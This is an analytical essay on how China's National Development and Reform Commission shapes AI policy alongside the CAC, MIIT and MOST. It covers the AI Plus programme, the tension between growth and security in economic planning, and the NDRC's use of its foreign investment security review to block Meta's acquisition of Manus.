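# The NDRC in China's AI governance: industrial policy, security and safety

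## The NDRC and the agencies that regulate AI in China

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts China's economic plans and coordinates its industrial policy. It is a ministry under the State Council, the executive branch of the Chinese government. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly planning, investment and coordination, while other agencies write and enforce most of the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, controls which AI services may reach the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry standards and now leads ethics review of AI projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and coordinates science ethics in general.

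### The planning ministry

The NDRC formally ranks with the other ministries, but its remit is much wider. Its stated functions cover long-term and annual plans, the total volume of fixed-asset investment, state-set prices, foreign capital and the approval of key projects. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, calls it a "super ministry" that attracts top talent and has significant power over funding. It also has close ties to the leadership. He Lifeng, a former chairman, is now a vice premier and handles economic issues with the United States, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs the commission.

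Within the NDRC, AI falls mainly to the Department of Innovation and High-Technology Development. The US-China Business Council's *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)* (2020), a directory of the commission's offices, lists the department's work as drafting plans for high-tech industry, promoting investment in emerging sectors and coordinating the digital economy. It doesn't mention inspecting products or punishing companies. The directory is six years old, but the department still handles AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. When the NDRC presented the programme to the press, the department's deputy head, Zhang Kailin, promised coordination to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*.

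The NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to get more economic value out of data. Until then the CAC had led on data and treated it as something to regulate. The new body took some of that power from the CAC. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese documents on AI risk use one word, *anquan* (安全), where English has two. A translator's note to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) explains that *anquan* covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. Translators have to choose between them, and their choice can change what a policy seems to be about. The word could apply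 to a medical model that gives wrong doses, a stolen dataset or a chatbot that talks about Tiananmen.

Context usually shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. In rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), it has mostly meant security, particularly "content security", the regulator's term for keeping politically unwelcome material offline. In economic plans it often means national security. Some cases are ambiguous. Article 3 of the CAC's 2023 rules on chatbots, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, commits the state to giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, and either English word fits. Headlines saying that a Chinese ministry has embraced "AI safety" are therefore worth checking against the original Chinese.

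### What the CAC, MIIT and MOST can do

Of the four agencies, the CAC has the most direct control over AI companies, because it can keep a product from the public. Its power over chatbots comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

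The filing goes into the algorithm registry, an online database that dates from the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that a developer submits a security self-assessment and information on how it trained the algorithm, including the datasets. The public sees only a limited version. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan.

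The CAC's standing in the Communist Party adds to its influence. It doubles as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. As Sheehan reconstructed its rulemaking process in 2023, the CAC brings an issue to the Party leadership, writes the draft itself, and adds other ministries as co-signatories when the draft becomes final. Their signatures build bureaucratic support and help with enforcement.

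MIIT works more directly with industry. It co-signs the CAC's AI rules, and bodies under it, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, do much of the testing and certification. Its characteristic power is setting technical standards. The 2024 guidelines, which MIIT issued with the CAC, the NDRC and the national standards agency, set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, on subjects from chips and compute centres to large models and *anquan*. In August 2026 a vice minister, Xin Guobin, put the number of key AI standards so far at nearly 200, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026). That is a running total, so it does not show by how much MIIT beat its target. Chinese law makes industry standards voluntary unless something else, such as a regulation or a contract, requires them.

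The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds research and is a key funder of major national projects. Until recently, it also led on ethics. In September 2023, ten bodies led by MOST issued the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial measures on ethics review for all of science and technology. Article 4 requires organisations in the life sciences, medicine and AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive fields. Neither the NDRC nor the CAC was among the issuing bodies.

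For AI, the lead on ethics has since passed to MIIT. On 20 March 2026 ten agencies signed separate trial measures on AI ethics review. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists MIIT first among the signatories, the NDRC second, MOST fourth and the CAC eighth. Under Article 29, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), MOST coordinates the supervision of science ethics across all fields, and MIIT, together with other departments, is responsible for AI. MIIT also interprets the measures. In May it started a pilot programme in provinces that already host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

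### How the lead moved

The agencies' relative positions changed a good deal between 2017 and 2025. Singer and Sheehan divide those years into four periods and explain the changes by how confident Chinese leaders felt about the country's technology and how the economy was doing. The leadership tightened control over technology companies when the technology and the economy both looked strong, and loosened it when both looked weak.

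MOST led AI policy during the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020. On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan was mainly about growth, though it included a timetable for regulation. MOST coordinated the work, set up expert committees and directed money to research and applications. The CAC had a marginal role, and there was little binding regulation. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity investment in AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

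In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, the CAC took over. By then, recommendation algorithms were choosing news and videos for hundreds of millions of people, which worried the Party because it was used to setting the agenda itself. The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023. MIIT and the police ministry co-signed both sets of rules, but neither MOST nor the NDRC signed either one.

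The "Catch-Up Era" began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suddenly made Chinese AI look behind. The United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips, China's economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, still followed the old approach. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data, a standard that no developer of a large model could realistically meet. Scholars publicly objected, and companies such as Baidu lobbied in private. The final Interim Measures in July were much softer, and this time the NDRC co-signed them.

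Singer and Sheehan see significance in the NDRC's place on that list, second after the CAC, because the order of signatures in China partly reflects influence. The order is probably weaker evidence than it looks. After the lead agency, the signatories follow the State Council's standard order of ministries, in which the NDRC precedes education, science and industry, so it would have come second whatever its influence. The same sequence appears in the 2026 ethics measures. The NDRC's decision to sign is stronger evidence, because it did not sign the two earlier sets of rules. Singer and Sheehan also cite a newer procedure, which the NDRC helped to promote, for checking how draft regulations would affect the economy and business confidence.

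MOST, meanwhile, was losing influence for a different reason. In 2023 the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and housed the commission's office in MOST. This brought the ministry closer to the Party's centre but took away many of its day-to-day functions. MIIT took over several of them, including responsibility for the high-tech development zones. China Policy's *industry ministry sets up high-tech department for future industries* describes how MIIT later created a High-Tech Department with a division for "future industries". People at MOST now call the ministry "the OSTP of China", after the White House's science policy office. It still advises the leadership on where AI is heading but has a largely indirect role in domestic regulation.

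The last period, the "Crossroads Era", began in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Confidence returned while the economy stayed weak, so the two forces in Singer and Sheehan's account now pulled in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan listed the period's key agency as "TBD". About a month later, the State Council issued AI Plus, and the NDRC was assigned to lead its implementation.

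In a 2026 comparison, Sheehan calls the CAC "the regulator" and the NDRC "the coordinator", and describes MOST as having the broad view of the science and MIIT as providing "tech support". Sheehan would send American officials to the CAC to discuss testing frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), but considers the NDRC the better counterpart for AI policy as a whole.

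According to Sheehan, the leadership gave the NDRC the task of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced it. One account Sheehan has heard is that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government. Sheehan could not confirm this, and thinks it unclear how well the coordination works. The 2025 paper makes a similar claim about the NDRC's rise, but Sheehan co-wrote it, so it is hardly independent support. In the public record, the 2023 signature, the National Data Administration and AI Plus all fit Sheehan's account. They show that the NDRC's influence over AI policy is growing, but are much weaker evidence of whether it can overrule the CAC when the two disagree.

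### A chatbot's route through the system

Suppose a private Chinese company trains its own large language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

An AI company first needs computing power, which the NDRC influences indirectly. The commission's early role in AI came through "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a project to build data centres in the west of the country to meet demand in the east. The project has since grown into a plan for an integrated national computing network. A company that rents capacity in one of these data centres benefits from NDRC planning without applying to the NDRC. If it wants to build a very large data centre of its own, it may deal with the commission more directly, because the NDRC has a say in approving key investment projects.

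A chatbot developer could seek funding from several sources. MOST funds major research projects. The NDRC could offer another route through its planned innovation centres for emerging industries. LexisNexis' *NDRC Seeks Comments on Administrative Measures for National Emerging Industry Innovation Centers* summarises draft rules under which a centre could seek support from the central budget and the NDRC would evaluate it every three years. These centres bring companies together with universities and users, so a developer would more likely join one as a partner than receive a grant alone. Foreign investment might also involve the NDRC, which houses the office for the security review of such investment.

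During development, the company may have to pass an ethics review. The 2026 measures apply to AI work that could pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order or health, which plausibly includes a general-purpose chatbot. The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable committee. The application covers the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, expected users, and a plan for handling risks and emergencies. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members must attend the meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and reviews it again at least once a year.

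So far no official has had to approve anything. That can change if the model can influence public opinion, because MIIT and MOST have put such models on a list that requires a second review by outside experts. For a private company, the provincial authorities organise this review. But Article 26 has an exception that fits this case well. The company may be able to skip the expert review if a filing for generative AI already makes compliance with ethics requirements a condition. Much of the official scrutiny of a public chatbot could then return to the CAC.

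The Interim Measures do not yet apply to a model in development, because they cover services to the public in mainland China and leave out research and internal use. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, argue in *平衡与发展* that this greatly reduces the compliance burden at that stage. The exemption also means that a company could train a very capable model and use it in-house without triggering the CAC's filing for generative AI.

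Before the public launch, the company must complete the security assessment and file directly with the CAC. Technical documents from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, guide both steps. CAC teams have paid particular attention to how models respond to politically sensitive questions. The NDRC signed the rules behind this procedure, but the company does not file with it, and the NDRC does not test the chatbot.

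The CAC continues to regulate the service after it launches. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement. If the company then sells its model to manufacturers, it will also deal with MIIT's standards and the testing bodies that apply them.

The NDRC becomes involved again when the company looks for customers. Under AI Plus, officials want hospitals, factories and government offices to use AI, and a developer is most likely to feel the commission's influence in a pilot project with one of them. Even then, the company may deal mainly with local officials, who set their own targets in response to signals from Beijing. Liaoning province, for example, responded to the early AI Plus campaign with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

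## How economic planning sets growth against security

AI Plus, the programme behind those pilot projects, mainly aims to spread AI quickly, but it also has to account for *anquan*. Chinese planners' standard formula for this is "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), where the verb, *tongchou*, means planning several things as a whole. The formula requires officials to pursue both aims but has no rule for when they conflict. Officials have to infer the priority from the rest of a document, for example from which aim has a number and a deadline, or which failure could get them dismissed.

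### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the founding text of AI Plus, is an opinion (意见), a type of document that sets direction and tasks for officials, usually without penalties for companies. The State Council dated it 21 August 2025, released it five days later and addressed it to provincial governments and ministries. Companies can't really violate it, but they can gain or lose business as officials carry it out.

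The State Council issued the opinions in its own name and did not credit any ministry with drafting them. The NDRC explained them to the press and is the only ministry given its own task in the text, which says it "shall strengthen overall coordination". That wording does not authorize the commission to overrule the CAC or punish a province that falls behind, so its influence has to come from powers it already has, such as its say over investment projects.

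The programme consists of six "actions" and eight supports. The actions bring AI into science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation, and include specific uses such as crop breeding, medical diagnosis and bidding for public contracts. The supports are models, data, computing power, a better environment for applications, open-source software, talent, policy and law, and finally security.

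Only adoption has numerical targets. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables. The State Council did not define whether the rate is a percentage of households, users, devices sold or something else. It is not the share of the economy that will run on AI, since someone who replaces an old phone with an AI phone might count towards the target without working any differently.

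In July 2026 an MIIT official said that AI penetration among major large and medium-sized enterprises had passed 30 percent, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That figure is arguably more useful, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the 70 percent target, so it can't show whether China is on course to meet that target.

The safety passage is item 14, the last of the supports, and takes up about 95 of the roughly 3,000 words in the English translation. In it, the State Council names three risks: "black-box" models (whose workings people cannot inspect), hallucinations (false output that looks plausible) and algorithmic bias. It wants AI applications to be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy", and it tells officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It also calls for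 supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" and varies with the type and level of risk.

These are loosely defined tasks for the government. Item 14 has no deadline and no responsible agency. It does not set a capability level at which developers must test a model or require anyone to report accidents. The three risks are all defects that make a product less reliable and therefore harder to sell, so fixing them would also help adoption. The State Council does not mention the misuse of AI to build weapons, and the closest it comes to addressing loss of control is a general wish, under global cooperation, for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable".

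The 3 percent figure is a slight undercount, because relevant lines appear elsewhere. On policy and law, the State Council calls for work on AI legislation and ethics codes, and for officials to "optimize" the security assessment and filing system, which could mean making it stricter or easier. On livelihoods, it wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment. Other lines favor looser control, such as the call for officials to allow more trial and error when they test applications.

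The programme contains a conflict that nothing in item 14 helps to settle. As part of the consumption action, the State Council promotes AI companionship apps and "emotional consumption". But Singer reports in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that technical experts convened by the CAC's standards committee, TC260, count emotional dependence on AI companions among the risks of AI.

### AI in power grids and mines

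Two weeks after AI Plus, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued their own plan for the energy sector. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) covers eight areas, from power grids to coal, oil and gas. By 2027 the agencies want at least five specialised large models in deep use, ten or more demonstration projects, 100 technical standards and work on 100 typical applications. By 2030 they want China's energy AI to be generally at a world-leading level.

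*Anquan* appears repeatedly in this document, usually in reference to the energy system, where it means a secure supply of electricity or fewer accidents in dangerous workplaces. AI would monitor dams for defects, send robots into high-radiation areas of nuclear plants and take people out of open-pit mines. Discussions of "AI safety" tend to miss this kind of safety benefit because they focus on harm from the technology itself.

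The agencies say much less about what happens if a model fails. They list "black-box algorithms" as a technical bottleneck, alongside data silos and the high energy use of computing. They ask for research on explainability and for stronger security in models and applications. They also want the sector to "explore" a security governance system and a platform for testing AI applications against standards. Meanwhile, they encourage work on AI for grid dispatch and on agents that would monitor the condition of power equipment, make decisions about it and carry them out.

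A power company following this plan would therefore have numerical targets for deploying models, but no new test to run on a model before using it to help operate the grid. Opinions can't override existing law, so ordinary safety rules for grids and reactors still apply. The NDRC deferred the question of whether a large model's errors can be caught under those rules.

### The July 2026 briefings

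China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, runs until 2030. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-technology department, set out five lines of work on AI for those years. 每经网's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026) lists them as innovation, applications, cooperation across the industry, international openness and, last, making AI safe and controllable.

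Safety still came last on the list, but the risks named had changed since AI Plus. Wang named data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information, which result largely from how people use AI, whereas the State Council had named defects in models. Wang also promised faster legislation and said that AI must remain under human control. This is the earliest planning statement discussed here in which an NDRC official explicitly calls for human control.

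The commission's monthly press conference on 31 July illustrates the formula. Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman, began with growth, saying that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30 percent, according to 中工网's *国家发改委：人工智能相关行业保持30%以上高增长* (2026). China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips had gone into service, and Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. Jiang did not explain which industries count as "AI-related", so the 30 percent is hard to check or compare with other figures.

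Jiang also estimated that computing networks should attract 4 trillion yuan (about $589 billion) in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That averages 800 billion yuan a year. By comparison, Xi Jinping had said two weeks earlier that China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The two figures measure different things, but investing that much each year is a large bet on future demand.

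Jiang then promised that the NDRC would make AI, "this thousand-*li* horse", run both fast and steadily. A thousand-*li* horse (千里马) is a legendary steed that can cover a thousand *li*, or about 500 kilometres, in a day. Jiang borrowed the image from Xi (2026), whose speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July, transcribed by Xinhua in *Full text*, described a "fine steed" galloping "with both speed and stability". Jiang's use of the image is good evidence that the NDRC was following the leadership's line, but poor evidence of the commission's own views.

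Running fast meant research, applications and cooperation across the industry. Running steadily meant an AI law, risk monitoring and international governance, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service. Jiang described the aim as a "dynamic balance" between development and security. He also discussed risks beyond technical failures. According to 证券时报's *发改委：坚持人工智能发展由人主导、与人为善* (2026), the spokesman mentioned responding to the shocks that AI could cause to the economy, employment and the distribution of income. These are a planning ministry's concerns, whereas the CAC is concerned with what chatbots tell their users.

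### Waste as a form of risk

At the same briefing, the NDRC promised to cut waste and improve efficiency in building computing infrastructure, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). The NDRC doesn't quite treat waste as a safety matter, but waste is probably the AI risk that Chinese planners know best, and their own targets help to create it.

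When Beijing names a priority industry, provinces and cities set their own targets and compete for the companies. If many of them build similar data centres or subsidise similar start-ups, the country ends up with idle capacity and price wars. The Chinese term for this is "involution" (内卷), competition that gets fiercer without producing much gain. In August 2025 the NDRC promised to prevent this kind of "disorderly competition" in AI. In July 2026 Wang proposed that regions specialise in different parts of the industry so that they complement each other.

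The task has become more urgent as the sums have grown. *从发改委连续三场发布会看中国人工智能发展* (2026), a state media commentary by 玉渊谭天, points out that July's NDRC briefing was the third monthly briefing in a row to deal with computing power, a subject the commission had rarely commented on before 2026. The NDRC now has to attract trillions of yuan from private investors while keeping local governments from competing for the same money with duplicate projects.

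On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), a set of guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from technology and higher productivity. Tao and Ma (2026) report in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* that the guidelines contain 19 measures, with a large rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) as the core indicator. Because the Party's Central Committee co-issued them, the guidelines carry more political weight than AI Plus, which the State Council issued alone.

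The leadership warned officials against bubbles, oversized projects and the blind pursuit of novelty. According to Xinhua's summary of the guidelines, officials who cause major losses by rushing in or investing blindly will be held to account. Researchers at institutes under the NDRC helped explain the guidelines on state television. One of them, Liu Zhenzhong, listed what local governments must not do, including copying fashionable projects and "burning money", according to 央视财经's *事关新质生产力，中共中央、国务院重磅发布* (2026).

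The tenth measure is devoted to AI. It calls for AI across all industries and ends with a sentence on systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". AI Plus had called for the same three systems fourteen months earlier, and Xi and Jiang had both repeated the call in July. So by October the systems were an established part of official policy, but the leadership was still telling officials to build them.

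The wording is stricter for some other industries. Under the seventh measure, commercial space and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft) may develop "on the premise of ensuring safety". This makes safety a precondition, whereas for AI it is a task to carry out alongside expansion. The fifteenth measure, in Yicai's copy of the guidelines, calls for stronger governance of AI and biology but fewer on-site inspections of businesses. The threat of punishment covers officials who lose money, but the AI measure has no equivalent for officials who approve unsafe systems.

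### How well "development-first" fits

"Development-first" is a common label for this approach, meaning that AI policy should above all raise growth and adoption, with risk handled as a condition of that growth. The best evidence for this label is that adoption has numerical targets and deadlines, while safety has neither. The computing build-out is also part of what Xinhua describes as a "Six Networks" investment drive to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, so slowing it would do economic harm well beyond the AI industry.

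Other evidence for the label is weaker than it looks. AI Plus is a plan for spreading AI, so its short safety passage reflects the NDRC's job more than the priorities of the whole state. China's binding rules on chatbots are in the CAC's measures. The order of items in a speech is also weak evidence. Xi put risk second of four points in Shanghai, ahead of international governance. Ten days earlier, Wang had put it last of five.

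A more basic objection is also that the label presents a phase as a fixed preference. In Singer and Sheehan's account, Beijing tightens control over AI as its confidence in growth and technology rises, and loosens it as that confidence falls. By mid-2026 Beijing had plenty of reason to be confident in the technology, but it was still looking to computing investment to support demand. Their account would predict pressure both to tighten and to loosen control, which is roughly what the documents show. The 70 percent target stayed in place while officials talked more about legislation and human control.

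Almost any mixture of policies would fit that prediction, and the wording of plans can't really test it. Binding obligations could, so the planned AI Law will be more informative than any of the statements made in July.

The label fits the NDRC reasonably well, with one correction. The commission does restrain AI development, and the leadership is prepared to punish officials for the wrong kind of growth. So far, though, the commission has restrained development mostly out of concern about wasted capital, and much less often out of concern about dangerous models.

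### The case that rapid adoption could backfire

Looking ahead to 2026, Singer describes two ways AI Plus could go wrong. In the more familiar one, it fails to stimulate China's economy. Venture capital may be too scarce while local governments are short of cash, provinces may waste money competing with each other, or the technology may hit unexpected limits. China would then have to find another source of growth.

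Singer considers success the more challenging scenario, because if AI spreads as fast as planned, it could disrupt society faster than the state can respond. Singer is particularly concerned about graduates. Students who enter university at 18 may find that their field has changed completely by the time they are 22, and if jobs for people with prestigious science and engineering degrees disappear, the government faces a threat to social stability. Singer argues that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a corresponding increase in disruption.

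NDRC policy addresses the first scenario fairly well, at least on wasteful competition. Regional specialisation and the threat of punishment are both meant to curb it, and they give officials a personal reason to be careful. These measures may not be enough, since the same officials are still under pressure to show results on AI.

The answers to the second are less developed. AI Plus includes employment risk assessment and a promise to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. Wang wanted AI to create new jobs and to be used first for dirty, dangerous and exhausting work. That would protect some workers, but it does little for the graduates Singer describes, who mostly hope for office jobs. Singer also reports a rumour that the NDRC was commissioning a large study of AI and the labour market, which would at least give it evidence to plan with.

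Singer doesn't estimate how many jobs are at risk or how soon, and accepts that AI could create many new white-collar jobs. The official targets are also less closely tied to unemployment than Singer suggests, because China could reach the 70 percent target largely by selling new phones and cars. The danger to jobs would come from companies reorganising their work around AI, which the target doesn't measure. If that starts to happen quickly, the NDRC will have to decide whether to slow adoption, and neither AI Plus nor the July statements set a level of job losses at which it should.

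## The NDRC's legal powers over AI companies and its joint rules

If the NDRC decided to slow AI down, it would have few legal means of stopping a company. Most of its AI documents are non-binding opinions, and the binding AI rules it has signed leave enforcement mainly to other agencies. Its main power to compel companies is the foreign investment security review, which lets it block or undo foreign investments on national security grounds. In April 2026 the commission used this review to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins.

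### How the security review works

China reviews foreign investments for security under the *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Commerce issued jointly and which took effect on 18 January 2021. The two agencies jointly head the review office, which is part of the NDRC.

Foreign investors, or the Chinese parties to their deals, must file before any investment in the arms industry or near military sites. For a longer list of civilian sectors, filing is compulsory only if the investment bears on national security and gives the investor actual control. The list includes "key technologies" and important information technology and internet services, but doesn't mention AI by name. Even a small shareholder has actual control if its votes or contracts give it major influence over the company's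 business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

The parties submit their investment plan and explain whether it affects national security. The review then has up to three stages:

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial screening | 15 working days | No review needed, or ordinary review |
| Ordinary review | 30 working days | Cleared, or special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, extendable | Cleared, cleared with conditions, or prohibited |

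The parties can't go ahead with the investment while they wait. The limits add up to 105 working days, or about five months, but a review can take longer. Time the parties spend supplying extra documents doesn't count, and the count starts over if they change the plan.

Investors cannot reliably avoid the review by not filing, because the office can demand a filing and anyone, including a competitor, can suggest that it investigate. If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation before the investment. The Measures set no fines, but companies that submit false documents or refuse to file get a negative entry in the state credit system. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the Manus case, notes that the Foreign Investment Law bars the parties from challenging a decision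 in court or through administrative reconsideration.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that can code an app or carry out market research with little supervision. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, built the early version, according to press reports that Chambers cites. A Singapore company with a similar name became the product's official developer. After Manus launched in March 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it.

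That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and closed its Chinese offices. This let it get around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but the press put it at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

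On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would work with other departments to assess the deal, and listed the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and mergers. The NDRC administers some of the outbound investment rules, which gave it another possible basis for getting involved in the case. No ministry has publicly found that Manus broke any of the listed rules.

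The NDRC announced the prohibition on 27 April. According to Xinhua's English version, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the review office had decided "to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The announcement was one line long. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reported that the commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

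Outsiders therefore can't tell when the security review began, whether Meta had filed or whether the NDRC had offered conditions. Chambers suggests that officials had probably negotiated with the parties and failed to reach agreement, since the Measures provide for consultation and revised plans. This is a plausible guess based on how the procedure should work.

It also isn't obvious why Chinese rules on investment in China applied when an American company bought a Singaporean one. Chambers suggests an explanation, which the NDRC has never confirmed, based on two pieces of wording. The Measures cover investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, and the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in the Singapore company. On this reading, Manus kept the same product, technology and team after it left Beijing, and Meta's purchase would have put that project under American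 control.

The unwinding took months. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

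On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus would delete data that some users had generated since the day of the acquisition, and gave them until 23 August to back it up. Shares are easier to return than data that Meta's engineers have already seen or knowledge they have gained, so the parties could probably never fully undo the deal. By October Manus was competing again in China's AI agent market with $500 million in financing, according to *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026).

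### What the NDRC was protecting

The NDRC gave no reasons for blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus, so accounts of its motives come from others. Dylan Loh, a scholar quoted in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), thought Beijing wanted to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes that officials probably saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese regulation and did not want to strengthen an American competitor.

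MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) goes too far in stating that the authorities were "explicitly" tying technical talent to national security, because the announcement doesn't mention talent. The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials advised two Manus executives not to leave China, which would support such a link, but the Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of this.

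These accounts all concern *anquan* in the sense of national security, specifically who controls a valuable technology. They don't suggest that Manus was dangerous to use. Meta stood to gain the software that turns a model into an agent, and Manus's users, data and engineers. It would not have gained a Chinese frontier model because, as Crellin notes, Manus ran on Western language models and built none of its own.

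The foreign investment review has a different purpose from preventing harm by AI models. If the Manus agent tended to delete customers' files, it would do so just as often under Tencent's ownership as under Meta's. A Chinese lab with no foreign investors could train a far more dangerous system without facing the review. The NDRC could perhaps attach safety conditions to a foreign purchase, since the Measures allow conditions that remove a threat to national security, but the review would still cover only companies with foreign investors.

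### The precedent and its costs

Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The main lesson lawyers have drawn is that Chinese officials will look at where a company's technology, staff and data come from, even if the company has moved its registration abroad. Zhou advises buyers to check before signing anything whether a filing is needed. Chambers recommends making regulatory approval a condition of closing, so that the parties don't have to separate merged companies afterwards.

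It is much less clear how strong the Chinese connection has to be. A founder who leaves China before writing any code is probably safe, but one who leaves with a finished product and a team may not be. Companies can infer very little about the cases in between from one unexplained decision.

Zhou compares the review with those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which also has broad discretion to block deals. The two countries differ more in how much they explain their decisions. When the United States tried to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Congress published its reasons, and TikTok took its case to the Supreme Court, where it lost in January 2025. Meta had no comparable right of appeal in China.

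The main objection is that the decision could hurt the industry it was meant to protect. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted a chill across China's AI sector. Venture capitalists back start-ups partly in the hope of selling them, so they have less reason to invest if they can't sell to the richest American buyers. Ambitious founders also have more reason to leave China before they have built anything the NDRC could claim. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) notes that China's securities regulator was also tightening the rules on "red chip" structures, which let Chinese businesses list through offshore holding companies. That threatened another way for investors to cash out.

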